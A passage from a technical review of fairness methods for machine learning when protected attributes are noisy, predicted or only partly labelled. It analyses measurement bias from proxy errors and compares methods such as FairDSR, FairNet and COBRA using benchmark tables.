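Unless a + b is 1, a measured gap of zero implies a true gap of zero. When the measured gap is small but not zero, the true gap can be larger. In this example, training has to keep the measured gap below 3 points to keep the true gap below 5. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) estimate the error rates, tighten the fairness limit by the factor a + b − 1, and can then run any ordinary fairness algorithm on the noisy labels. The same formula holds for equal opportunity if a and b refer only to people with Y = 1.

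The shares a and b can be much lower than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose it labels 90% of each group correctly, but group 1 is only 10% of the population. Among 1,000 people, it correctly assigns 90 to group 1 and wrongly adds 90 of the 900 others. Then a is 50% and b is about 99%, so the measured gap is less than half the true one.

Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between groups, and penalties that square this difference, such as MMD, shrink by the square of the same factor. With two equally large groups and random errors in 30% of the labels, the difference falls to 40% of its true value and the penalty to 16%. FairSplit's penalty weights stayed the same, so the smaller penalty may partly explain why it lost its entire improvement at that error rate.

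### Errors related to the decision

The formula fails if the model treats mislabeled people differently from the rest of their group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan, and an attribute classifier uses only hair length and labels 80% of each group correctly. The table shows how many applicants the lender's model accepts.

| | Labelled as women | Labelled as men | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
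| Women | 40 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 40% |
| Men | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 80% |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 40 points. A fairness penalty based on these labels would not change the model.

Related errors can also create a gap where none exists. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, construct a case in which one feature determines the model's decision and is also the best available predictor of the attribute. The best attribute classifier therefore puts everyone the model accepts in one group and everyone it rejects in the other. The measured equal opportunity gap is then 100 percentage points although the true gap is zero, so assigning groups at random would give a better estimate.

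The attribute classifier's errors are often somewhat correlated with the model's predictions, because the two usually work from the same features. For example, US regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which predicts race from a person's surname and the racial composition of their neighbourhood. It is more likely to label a Black person as white if they live in a mostly white area. If that area is also richer, they are also more likely to get a loan. The people labelled as Black then come disproportionately from poorer areas, so the measured gap in loan approvals between Black and white applicants is exaggerated.

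In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested predictions of race on North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and linked these voters to car insurance premiums in their postcode areas. The prediction errors varied with the area's racial composition and economic conditions, and correlated with differences in premiums that the other variables did not explain. Disparities could therefore look smaller or larger than they were. Earlier mortgage studies that Xin and colleagues review also found errors in both directions.

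Soft labels have the same problem if their probabilities are wrong. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) warns that a ready-made race predictor may be badly calibrated once you account for other variables, and that the features it uses may affect income directly.

Independence is more plausible if the attribute classifier uses separate information, or if the errors are random by design, as in randomised response. For equal opportunity, it also holds for CGL's random labels, because they depend only on the task label. This is another reason, besides CGL's first proposition, to prefer random labels to hard guesses.

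A sample of people whose true group is known can test the assumption that label errors are independent of acceptance within each true group. The test compares the acceptance rates of correctly and wrongly labelled people in each group. A sample of 500 people with a 10% error rate contains only about 50 wrong labels, so even when the groups are pooled, the acceptance rate of wrongly labelled people has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the test would detect only strong dependence. The test has to use the finished model, because fairness training changes who gets accepted.

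### What an adversary learns from pseudo-labels

As FairGNN proved, an encoder that completely hides the pseudo-labels also hides the true attribute if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the representation Z within each true group. The factor a + b − 1 still matters because it also shrinks the total variation distance between the groups. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, a true distance of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 and the best discriminator's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, so the adversarial loss pushes the encoder towards the optimum less strongly.

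When the errors are related to Z, the adversary can miss part of the attribute. If the classifier recognises women by their hair, the adversary trains the encoder to hide hair length. Other traces of sex can remain if they don't help predict hair length. In the loan example, if Z is the decision itself, no discriminator can beat 50% at predicting the pseudo-labels, but a probe for true sex scores 70% by guessing "man" for everyone the model accepts. A probe trained and tested on pseudo-labels would not detect this, so it is worth keeping the few true labels for the probe.

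In practice, the damage is usually partial. Kenfack and colleagues found that existing fairness methods still reduced true unfairness when they used predicted attributes, but lost more accuracy than they did with true ones.

### How large the hidden gap can be

In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove a bound that needs no independence assumption. Let γⱼ be the total variation distance between the joint distributions of features and task label in true group j and predicted group j. If a model accepts every predicted group at the overall rate, its acceptance rate for true group j differs from the overall rate by at most γⱼ.

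This distance is hard to measure directly, but if the predicted group is as large as the true one, the distance is at most the share of the true group that the classifier mislabels. In the loan example, that share is 20% for both groups and the overall acceptance rate is 60%, so the true rates must lie between 40% and 80%. The example reaches both limits, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

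The same argument applies to representations. If Z has the same distribution in both predicted groups, the distance between its distributions in the true groups is at most γ₀ + γ₁, and so is the demographic parity gap of any classifier later trained on Z. In the example, this guarantees only that the gap is at most 40 points, which is too weak to be very useful.

The condition on group sizes matters most for minorities. If the true and predicted groups differ in size, the bound is the larger of the share of the true group that the classifier misses and the share of the predicted group that does not belong. In the earlier example with a 10% minority, the classifier misses 10% of the minority's members, but half of the people it labels as minority are not, so the bound for that group is 50 percentage points.

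A small set of examples with both true and predicted attributes is enough to check all of this, and it needs no task labels, at least for demographic parity. If the classifier mislabels 10 of 100 known members of a group, the estimated error rate is 10% with a standard error of 3 points. This estimate applies to the rest of the group only if the known members are representative of them.

Wang and colleagues also use the bound in training. One of their methods requires the model to be fair for every distribution within γⱼ of each predicted group's distribution. A second, less conservative method uses the probability that a member of each predicted group belongs to each true group. It requires the model to be fair under every split of these probabilities between accepted and rejected people that matches the known totals.

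They tested both methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on credit card data from Taiwan, with three levels of education. In each dataset, they assigned 10 to 50% of people to a random wrong group. Both methods satisfied the constraints for the true groups on average at every noise level. Applying ordinary constraints to the noisy groups violated the constraints for the true groups by a growing margin as the noise increased. The robust methods made more prediction errors, particularly the first.

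Ordinary training failed here even though the errors were random. This is consistent with the attenuation formula, because the constraints allowed each group's true positive rate to fall slightly short of the overall rate, and noise can make a large shortfall look small enough to be allowed. About 85% of the people in Adult are white, so with 30% of the labels wrong, most people labelled as Black would be white.

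*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends this work to several attributes at once, including ones with more than two values. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves a similar bound for a method that infers the groups itself. The more the inferred groups' distributions differ from the true ones, the further the method can fall short of training on the true groups.

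### The most accurate attribute classifier may not measure best

If the pattern of errors matters more than their number, accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing an attribute classifier. Awasthi and colleagues trained a model to predict income on the Adult dataset, then used several attribute classifiers to estimate its equal opportunity gap between men and women. The true gap was 11.5 points.

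| Attribute classifier | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | 84.3 | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8 | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4 | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression on marital status, occupation and relationship | 82.7 | 12.0 |

The least accurate classifier came closest to the true gap, while the support vector machine gave a gap nearly twice that size. The accuracies differ by less than 2 points, so the table shows only that small differences in accuracy are a bad guide to how close a classifier comes to the true gap, not that accuracy is irrelevant.

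Most of the estimates are too high, but unrelated errors can only shrink a gap. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed that the independence assumption clearly fails on Adult. This is probably because marriage influences both predictions. If the classifier tends to mislabel unmarried men as women, and the income model tends to predict low incomes for unmarried people, the predicted groups differ more than the real ones.

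Awasthi and colleagues prove that, when independence does hold, a classifier with a fixed number of errors distorts the gap least if all the errors fall in one group. Suppose the two groups are equally large among people with Y = 1, and the classifier mislabels 20% of these people in total. If it mislabels 20% of each group, the factor a + b − 1 is 0.6. If it mislabels 40% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, then a is 71% and b is 100%, so the factor rises to 0.71 and the gap is distorted less.

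An organisation can also estimate the factor from a labelled sample and divide the measured gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers from a video game. One model used age and skill rating to predict whether a player earned more than the median, and an attribute classifier predicted nationality from the player's name. Among players of the same nationality and wage level, names should have little relation to age or skill, and a test found almost no dependence.

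The true gap averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average. Correcting it with 100 labelled players reduced the average error to 5.4 points, while computing the gap directly from those 100 players gave an average error of 8.4 points. The attribute classifier therefore added useful information to a sample that was too small on its own.

On Adult, the correction made the estimate worse, presumably because dividing by a factor below 1 increases an estimate that is already too high. The corrected estimate was still better than the direct one. Anyone who plans to apply the correction should test for independence first.

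Awasthi and colleagues also derive an exact formula that does not assume independence. It also uses the attribute classifier's error rates among people the model accepts, and estimating these requires examples with A, Y and the model's decision. To reduce the number of labels needed, they request the true attribute for people with Y = 1 about whom the classifier is least certain. On the Adult dataset, this took far fewer labels than choosing people at random.

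Without any such joint examples, no attribute classifier is good enough to measure a model's gap reliably. Awasthi and colleagues show that for any imperfect model, two populations can look identical in the separate datasets even though the model's gap is zero in one population and 100 points in the other.

### Proxies that are right on average

Instead of hoping that errors are unrelated to decisions, one can train the attribute classifier so that they are. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, consider a data owner who knows A and gives a proxy â(x), a number that stands in for A, to others who will train the models. For demographic parity, the proxy must satisfy

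E[ A · h(x) ] / E[ A ] ≈ E[ â(x) · h(x) ] / E[ â(x) ]

for every model h that the others might choose, where h(x) is 1 if the model accepts x and 0 otherwise. The left side is the true acceptance rate of group 1 and the right side is the rate that the proxy implies. This property is called multiaccuracy. It allows the proxy to be wrong about nearly every individual if the errors cancel out among the people each model accepts.

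The hair-length classifier fails this test. The lender's model accepts 120 people, of whom 40 are women, but the classifier labels 60 as women. A multiaccurate proxy would assign these 120 people values that add up to about 40.

Training works like a game between two players. The first fits the proxy to the known attributes. The second searches for the model with the largest proxy error among the people it accepts, and the first then adjusts the proxy to reduce that error. For fairness in error rates, the search covers the people each model misclassifies, so the data owner also needs task labels, or at least a set of tasks the models might be used for.

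Diana and colleagues tested linear proxies and linear models on census data from New York State. They aimed for equal error rates between groups. On predicting income:

- With age as the attribute, the proxy worked almost as well as the true labels. Ordinary proxies could not bring the gap in error rates below about 1 point, but the multiaccurate one brought it close to zero.
- With race, the gap was about 0.3 points larger than with true labels, and the error rate about 1 point higher.
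- With sex, the smallest achievable gap was about 0.7 points larger.

On some other tasks the proxy failed and the models broke the fairness limit, though each failure was detectable during training. An ordinary linear regression, trained without the multiaccuracy constraints, often did well too.

The method assumes that the models come from a known and fairly simple class, and that some proxy of the permitted type is good enough. The only way to verify the second assumption is to find such a proxy. The experiments also used far more attribute labels than are available in the partial setting, since the income data alone covered about 101,000 people. In the theoretical bound, halving the share of the rarest group can multiply the required sample size by 32.

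A deep encoder makes the first assumption harder to meet. If the network can accept almost any set of people, the proxy must be right on average in almost every set, which amounts to knowing the correct probability for each x. A small labelled set cannot establish that, but it can be used to check a single finished model by comparing the true number of group members among the people the model accepts with the number the proxy implies.

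### Several weak proxies

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) argues that organisations should deliberately use inaccurate attribute classifiers and correct for the errors. In its COMPAS experiments, uncorrected predictions of race from surnames made disparities of more than 10 points appear to be about 2. They also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true.

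Their correction needs the classifiers' error rates but no true attributes. It gets these rates from how often three classifiers agree. Suppose the classifiers make errors independently. If each is right 70% of the time, all three agree on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of people. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 52%. The frequencies of all combinations of answers similarly give each group's error rates and size.

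Zhu and colleagues can estimate the error rates separately for people the model accepts and people it rejects, so their method allows errors to depend on the decision. But it requires that the classifiers' errors be independent of one another within each true group and that each classifier do better than chance.

On COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues used three name-based classifiers with an average accuracy of 69%. For seven models, the uncorrected estimate of the demographic parity gap was off by 41 to 51% of the true value. A correction with one set of error rates for everyone reduced this to between 11 and 31%. The theory favours separate rates for accepted and rejected people, but these did worse, and for two of the models they were no better than no correction. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' errors not being independent within these smaller groups. The correction that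 worked best on real predictions therefore still assumes that errors are unrelated to decisions.

The correction also helped when applied during training. On CelebA, a smile detector trained with noisy gender labels had a demographic parity gap of 5.8 points. The correction reduced the gap to between 1.5 and 4.5 points, depending on the image features used to simulate the second and third classifiers, and slightly raised accuracy. With true labels, the gap was 2.1 points.

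The privacy argument for a weak classifier is that it reveals less about each person. Randomly flipping 40% of its predictions satisfies a form of differential privacy with ε = 0.41, a stronger guarantee than the ε of about 1.1 in the randomised response example. But this protects only the published predictions. In the CelebA experiment, Zhu and colleagues weakened a gender classifier that was 93% accurate, and an organisation that did the same would still have the accurate version. Combining independent weak classifiers also recovers some of the lost accuracy, since a majority vote among three that are each 70% accurate is 78% accurate.

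Zhu and colleagues suggest checking independence with a statistical test on the predictions. Without true labels, such a test cannot distinguish classifiers that agree because they make the same mistakes from classifiers that agree because they are correct. Three classifiers that make the same mistakes always agree, so they appear to make no errors. A labelled sample can be used to detect the shared mistakes, but it can also be used to measure the error rates directly, which makes the second and third classifiers unnecessary.

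## How close partial supervision comes to full supervision

The theoretical bounds on the harm from wrong labels are too loose to predict what usually happens. A more direct test is to train the same method twice, once with a few attribute labels and once with all of them. For example, if plain training leaves a gap of 20 points, full labels reduce it to 4 and partial labels reduce it to 8, then partial labels achieve 12 of the 16 points of reduction possible with full labels, or 75%.

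Few studies report all three figures, but Kenfack and colleagues do. They make the surprising claim that FairDSR with 20% of the attribute labels can outperform fairness training with the true attributes on most of their benchmarks.

### True and guessed attributes in the same classifier

Kenfack and colleagues used 20% of each dataset to train the attribute classifier and hid the attribute in the other 80%. They trained the task models on 70% of the people in that second group and tested them on the rest. They trained the fully supervised reference on the same people, but with their true attributes.

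The exponentiated gradient algorithm enforced the fairness constraint by training a series of classifiers on reweighted data and combining them into one randomised classifier. Every method was trained to reach the smallest gap it could. The table shows averages over seven runs with logistic regression, in per cent and percentage points.

| Method | Attributes used | Adult: accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
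|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 85.1 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| True attributes | All | 82.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 63.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 20% | 82.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 63.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| CGL | 20% | 83.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 61.2 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| FairDSR, certain | 20% | 83.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 67.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| FairDSR, weighted | 20% | 84.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 67.2 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
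| FairDA | 20% | 80.9 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 66.8 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| FairRF | None | 83.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 66.9 | 28.9 | 31.9 |
| ARL | None | 85.0 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 67.2 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| DRO | None | 82.3 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 67.2 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| CVaR DRO | None | 82.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 66.8 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| KSMOTE | None | 81.4 | 30.2 | 16.0 | 67.0 | 28.6 | 32.1 |

On Adult, the parity gaps with true attributes, pseudo-labels and FairDSR's "certain" variant differ by less than the spread between runs. The test set of about 11,700 people is also too small to separate them, because even a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of about 0.6 points by chance. Partial labels may work as well as full ones here, but the experiment could not detect a small difference.

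On COMPAS, the certain variant was 4.2 points more accurate than the reference, but its parity gap was 5.3 points larger. The weighted variant was almost as accurate, and its parity gap was slightly smaller than the reference's, but its equal opportunity gap was 3 points larger. All the methods with partial labels left a larger equal opportunity gap than true attributes did, and with ordinary pseudo-labels the gap was more than twice as large.

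The five methods that use no attribute labels left nearly the whole parity gap in place. On COMPAS, their parity gaps were all within 1 point of plain training's. FairRF requires the user to specify which features correlate with the attribute. KSMOTE clusters the data and treats the clusters as groups. ARL, DRO and its variant CVaR DRO aim at worst-group accuracy, so it is unsurprising that they did not achieve parity.

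ARL's equal opportunity gap of 2.8 points on Adult seems to be an exception, and Kenfack and colleagues conclude that ARL can improve this measure. But they report a standard deviation of 9.0 points for that gap. Seven non-negative numbers with a mean of 2.8 cannot have a standard deviation above 7.4, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the two were swapped by mistake, ARL's gap is 9.0 points, which is no improvement on plain training.

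A result on CelebA has the same problem. The parity gap with pseudo-labels is reported as 0.8 points on average with a spread of 3.6, which is again impossible. If these two figures are swapped too, pseudo-labels were more accurate than true attributes (80.0% against 78.2%) but less fair, with a parity gap of 3.6 points against 0.8.

FairDSR's certain variant does not have this problem on CelebA, where it gives the clearest single result in favour of the claim. It reached 79.3% accuracy with a gap of 0.3 points, beating the reference on both measures.

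Two further tests gave mixed results. On LSAC, the dataset of law students, plain training had a parity gap of only 1.4 points, which left little room to compare methods. On Adult, with a small neural network instead of logistic regression, pseudo-labels gave a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for true attributes, and slightly lower accuracy. The certain variant had a gap of 0.9 points and was 1.7 points more accurate than the reference.

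### Why one result per method is not enough

A fairness method's accuracy and gap depend on how strictly it enforces the constraint. The COMPAS reference has 63.4% accuracy and a gap of 3.2 points at one setting. A looser constraint would have given higher accuracy and a larger gap. To compare the reference with FairDSR's certain variant, we need the reference's accuracy at a gap of 8.5 points.

We can calculate a minimum for that accuracy by assuming that an organisation uses the plainly trained model for a random 21% of people and the reference model for the other 79%. Its gap is then at most 0.21 × 28.5 + 0.79 × 3.2 = 8.5 points, and its accuracy is 0.21 × 68.1 + 0.79 × 63.4 = 64.4%. Training with a looser constraint could do better than this mixture, but the table doesn't show what accuracy it would reach. True attributes would beat FairDSR if that accuracy were 68%, but would lose if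 it were 66%.

A trade-off curve compares the accuracy of methods at different levels of fairness. To draw one for each method, Kenfack and colleagues trained models at many constraint strengths, took the median of seven runs at each, and kept only the results that no other result beat on both accuracy and fairness. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first method is more accurate at every level of fairness.

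With random forests, ordinary pseudo-labels gave reasonably good curves on Adult and COMPAS, but worse ones than true attributes. On CelebA, filling in each missing gender from the most similar examples worked about as well as using the true labels, probably because the filled-in genders were right 95% of the time. FairDSR's curves were better than those for true attributes on most datasets. With adversarial debiasing instead of exponentiated gradient, FairDSR still did better than true attributes on Adult, but worse on COMPAS.

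Part of the advantage on Adult also remained at lower label ratios. When the sensitive attribute was known for only 3% of the dataset, or about 1,465 people, accuracy fell slightly and fairness stayed about the same. FairDSR's curve was still better than that of ordinary pseudo-labels. This test covered only Adult, where the other features predict sex well.

### Can fewer labels really be better?

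An organisation that has recorded the sensitive attribute for everyone could always hide 80% of the values and run FairDSR, so full labels are never worse than partial ones if the organisation uses them well. When FairDSR beats the fully supervised reference, the reference must therefore be using its labels poorly.

The likely reason is that the reference applies the constraint to everyone, while FairDSR's certain variant trains only on people whose attribute is easy to predict. Kenfack and colleagues argue that applying the constraint to the others lowers accuracy and does little for fairness.

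Additional tests support this explanation. On Adult, FairDSR still did better than using the true attributes when the loss term that improves its uncertainty estimates was removed, and also when conformal prediction was used instead to select the certain examples. Selecting certain examples seems to matter more than how uncertainty is measured.

The missing experiment would select the same people but give the model their true attributes. If that version beat FairDSR, it would show that wrong labels still hurt performance and that selection accounts for all of FairDSR's advantage. Kenfack and colleagues suggest that their method could also help when all the attributes are known, which is consistent with the advantage coming from selection.

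### FairNet: correcting only some people

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) compares versions of one method that use none, some or all of the sensitive-attribute labels. The method starts with a network trained in the standard way and corrects its representations only for people who seem to belong to a minority group.

A small network, called the detector, takes the representation at an intermediate layer as input and estimates the probability that the person belongs to the minority. It learns from the examples labelled with the sensitive attribute.

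If the probability exceeds a threshold, FairNet switches on a small change to the network's weights. A layer with weight matrix W then uses W + UV, where U has few columns and V has few rows. This technique, called low-rank adaptation, adds few parameters. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has about 590,000 entries, while U and V together have 6,144 if U has four columns. In the CelebA experiments, the whole network grew from 29.57 to 29.77 million parameters.

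A contrastive loss trains U and V. For a minority example with representation z and task label y, it is

max( 0, distance from z to m₊ − distance from z to m₋ + margin )

where m₊ is the average representation of majority examples with the same task label, and m₋ is the average for a different task label. Suppose z is at a distance of 3 from m₊ and 2 from m₋, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is 1.5, and it falls to zero once z is closer to m₊ than to m₋ by at least 0.5. Like the contrastive loss of Nam and colleagues, this targets equalized odds.

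Zhou and colleagues also derive when the correction leaves overall accuracy intact. If q is the minority's share of the population, the change in accuracy is

q · (detection rate) · (minority's gain) − (1 − q) · (false alarm rate) · (majority's loss)

If a minority makes up 15% of the data, and a detector finds 90% of its members but wrongly flags 8% of everyone else, a gain of 8 points for the members it finds and a loss of 2 points for the people it wrongly flags raise overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. The formula assumes that the people the detector finds benefit as much as those it misses would. This may not hold, because the most unusual members of a minority could be both the hardest to detect and the most in need of correction.

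The table shows results on CelebA and on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The equalized odds gap is the average of the two differences.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | CelebA: accuracy | Worst group | Equalized odds gap | MultiNLI: accuracy | Worst group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 95.8 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 82.6 | 67.3 | 12.5 |
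| FairNet | None | 95.8 | 82.3 | 7.3 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 8.1 |
| FairNet | Some | 95.9 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 82.6 | 76.5 | 6.2 |
| Group DRO | All | 94.0 | 87.4 | 4.7 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
| FairNet | All, and at test time | 95.9 | 88.2 | 3.8 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 4.7 |

On CelebA, partial labels appear to keep 83% of the full version's improvement in worst-group accuracy and 74% of its reduction in the gap. But the full version also uses the true attribute of every test image, instead of a detector, to determine when to switch on the correction. Its lead therefore reflects both more training labels and access to everyone's attribute at decision time.

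The main results also do not state how many labels the partial version had. An appendix varies the label ratio on CelebA and uses the detector throughout, which makes it a better test:

| Label ratio | Labelled images | Minority detected | False alarms | Worst group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | – | – | 77.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 163 | 76.0 | 7.0 | 81.9 | 7.3 |
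| 0.5% | 813 | 86.7 | 7.7 | 83.5 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 1,627 | 89.5 | 8.0 | 84.7 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 16,269 | 93.9 | 7.0 | 85.5 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 162,688 | 95.8 | 4.1 | 86.0 | 5.9 |

With 1% of the labels, FairNet kept 84% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy and 86% of the reduction in the gap. The partial version in the main results reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, slightly higher than the run with all the labels, so it may have had far more labels than readers would expect from the name "partial".

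FairNet's detector did about as well with no labels as it did when trained on 163 labeled images. Without labels, it flags images whose representations are outliers, which found 74% of the minority with 8% false alarms.

One reservation about these results is that the "sensitive attributes" are much easier to detect than ethnicity or religion. On CelebA, the task is to recognise whether a person is male, and the sensitive attribute is blond hair. On MultiNLI, the sensitive attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not", which a simple word search could find.

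It is also unclear which group is the worst group. Zhou and colleagues define it as the worse of the two hair-colour groups, but the figures fit better if it is blond men, who make up about 1% of CelebA. Blond people as a whole make up about 15% of the images, so if their accuracy rose by 10 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would rise by 1.5 points. The actual rise was only 0.1 points.

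The choice of the detector's threshold raises a further doubt. Increasing it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.2% to 82.1%. The partial and unlabelled versions are supposed to have no attribute labels for validation, yet Zhou and colleagues describe choosing the threshold for a good balance between detections and false alarms, which requires such labels. An organisation with only 163 labels might not find as good a threshold.

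FairNet coped well with noisy labels. With random noise in 60% of the detector's training labels, worst-group accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 86.2% without noise. It fell to the level of plain training only when the labels were all noise. FairSplit lost its entire improvement when Shkabrii and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. In FairNet, a wrong detection gives one person the wrong version of the network, and the noise may not have affected the averages that define the correction.

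### Spreading labels through clusters

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, the May 2026 study of compressed training sets, reports a much less favourable result. Ordinary compression, or distillation, makes the synthetic images match the average representation of each class, which mostly reflects the majority group. The study's method, COBRA, averages each group separately, then weights these averages equally.

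COBRA clusters images by their raw pixels and fills in missing attributes by majority vote within each cluster. The table shows the worst gap, measured as in the CGL experiments. The synthetic sets had ten images per class.

| Dataset | Ordinary distillation | 5% known | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100.0 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
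| Clothing on coloured backgrounds | 100.0 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| Faces (BFFHQ) | 44.8 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 15.7 |
| Objects in colour or grey (CIFAR10-S) | 56.3 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 43.5 | 20.2 |

On the coloured digits, where colour is the attribute, COBRA kept 93% of its improvement with half the labels and 53% with 5%. On BFFHQ, a collection of faces with gender as the attribute, it kept only 35% with three quarters of the labels and 11% with 5%. The results on CIFAR10-S were similar.

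The number of wrong labels alone cannot easily explain such a large loss. With 75% of the attributes known, at most 25% of the labels can be wrong. In a separate test with 20% of the BFFHQ gender labels deliberately made wrong, the gap was 28.1 points, compared with 34.6 points for the cluster labels. The cluster labels' errors were probably systematic, because images with similar pixels get the same label.

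The weakness is probably in the clustering, because CIFAR10-S should be an easy case. Its attribute is whether an image is colour or greyscale, which a program can tell by checking whether each pixel's red, green and blue values are equal. A classifier trained on the 2,500 images with known labels at the 5% ratio would probably learn this almost perfectly. The results are therefore evidence against clustering raw pixels, but little evidence of how well partial labels could work with a better way of predicting the missing ones.

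The noise test also casts doubt on how much of the full-label improvement comes from knowing the attribute. When the study flipped half of the labels on CIFAR10-S, they contained no information about the two groups, yet the gap was 37.0 points, compared with 56.3 for ordinary distillation. Something other than the attribute must account for that part of the improvement, perhaps the additional real images that COBRA processes for each group. The study also has no run that uses only the images with known labels, so it does not show whether the cluster labels helped.

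### Representations and decisions on Adult

Methods that learn a fair representation by adversarial training leave much more of the gap on Adult than methods that constrain a classifier's decisions. The attribute is sex in every row:

| Method | Label ratio | Accuracy | Parity gap, plain training | Parity gap, method | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-FairVAE | 10% | 83.2 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 69% |
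| FairDA, neural network | 20% | 81.3 | 18.3 | 11.8 | 64% |
| FairDA, logistic regression | 20% | 80.9 | 17.1 | 8.7 | 51% |
| Constraint with pseudo-labels, logistic regression | 20% | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| FairDSR, certain, neural network | 20% | 81.8 | 18.3 | 0.9 | 5% |

FairDA uses adversarial training to transfer what it learns about the attribute from the labelled examples to the unlabelled ones. Its results come from a reimplementation by Kenfack and colleagues, who used the recommended settings, so better tuning might have improved them. The Semi-FairVAE result comes from a separate study by Wu and colleagues, which used half the label ratio and a different network. The studies also had different aims. Kenfack and colleagues pushed every method towards its smallest gap, whereas a representation that must stay useful for prediction may leave a much larger one.

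The difference probably has more to do with the training method than with missing labels. FairDA and the constrained classifiers had the same 20% of the labels, and Semi-FairVAE's gap hardly shrank when its label ratio rose from 10% to 50%. Constrained training tightens the constraint until the measured gap in the decisions closes, while an adversary affects the decisions only indirectly.

The smaller gap also offers less protection, because the constraint has no effect on classifiers that others later train on the same inputs.

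### How much of the gain remains

The last table compares results from across the field. The final column shows the share of the full-label improvement that partial labels kept, ignoring any difference in accuracy. Blank cells mean no comparable run with full labels exists. Lower figures are better except in the two rows for worst-group accuracy, where higher is better.

| Method and dataset | Measure | Label ratio | Plain training | Partial labels | Full labels | Gain kept |
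|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairSplit, CelebA | Demographic parity | 90% | 52.8 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 90% |
| FairSplit, CelebA | Demographic parity | 30% | 52.8 | 46.5 | 18.3 | 18% |
| Pseudo-labels with MFD, UTKFace | Worst gap | 10% | 39.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 | 22% |
| CGL with MFD, UTKFace | Worst gap | 10% | 39.0 | 27.3 | 24.0 | 78% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | About 0.5% | 47.2 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 96% |
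| FairDSR (certain), Adult | Demographic parity | 20% | 17.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 99% |
| FairDSR (certain), COMPAS | Demographic parity | 20% | 28.5 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 79% |
| FairDSR (weighted), COMPAS | Demographic parity | 20% | 28.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 102% |
| Worst-off DRO, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | About 10% | 45 | 49 | 80 | 11% |
| FairNet, CelebA | Equalized odds | 1% | 10.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 86% |
| COBRA, BFFHQ | Worst gap | 75% | 44.8 | 34.6 | 15.7 | 35% |
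| COBRA, BFFHQ | Worst gap | 5% | 44.8 | 41.6 | 15.7 | 11% |
| Semi-FairVAE, Adult | Demographic parity | 10% | 16.0 | 11.1 | | |
| FairCL, CelebA | Equalized odds | 5% | 36.2 | 16.8 | | |

The label ratio explains little of the variation in how much of the gain a method keeps. Spread Spurious Attribute kept 96% with about one label per 200 images, while COBRA kept 35% with labels for three of every four examples. The methods that kept the most used a trained classifier to predict the missing attributes, on data where the attribute is easy to predict. FairSplit at low label ratios and Worst-off DRO, which don't predict the attribute, kept much less. The two UTKFace rows show that how a method treats uncertain predictions can matter as much as the predictions themselves.

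All of these figures measure predictions for a single task, so they don't show whether a probe could recover more of A from an encoder trained with few labels than from one trained with all of them.

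## Whether the results hold outside the benchmarks

Outside the benchmarks, people decide whether to state their ethnicity, so the gaps in an organisation's records are usually not random. The organisation also usually lacks a fully labelled test set, so it must train, tune and test on the few records that include ethnicity.

### When people choose whether to disclose

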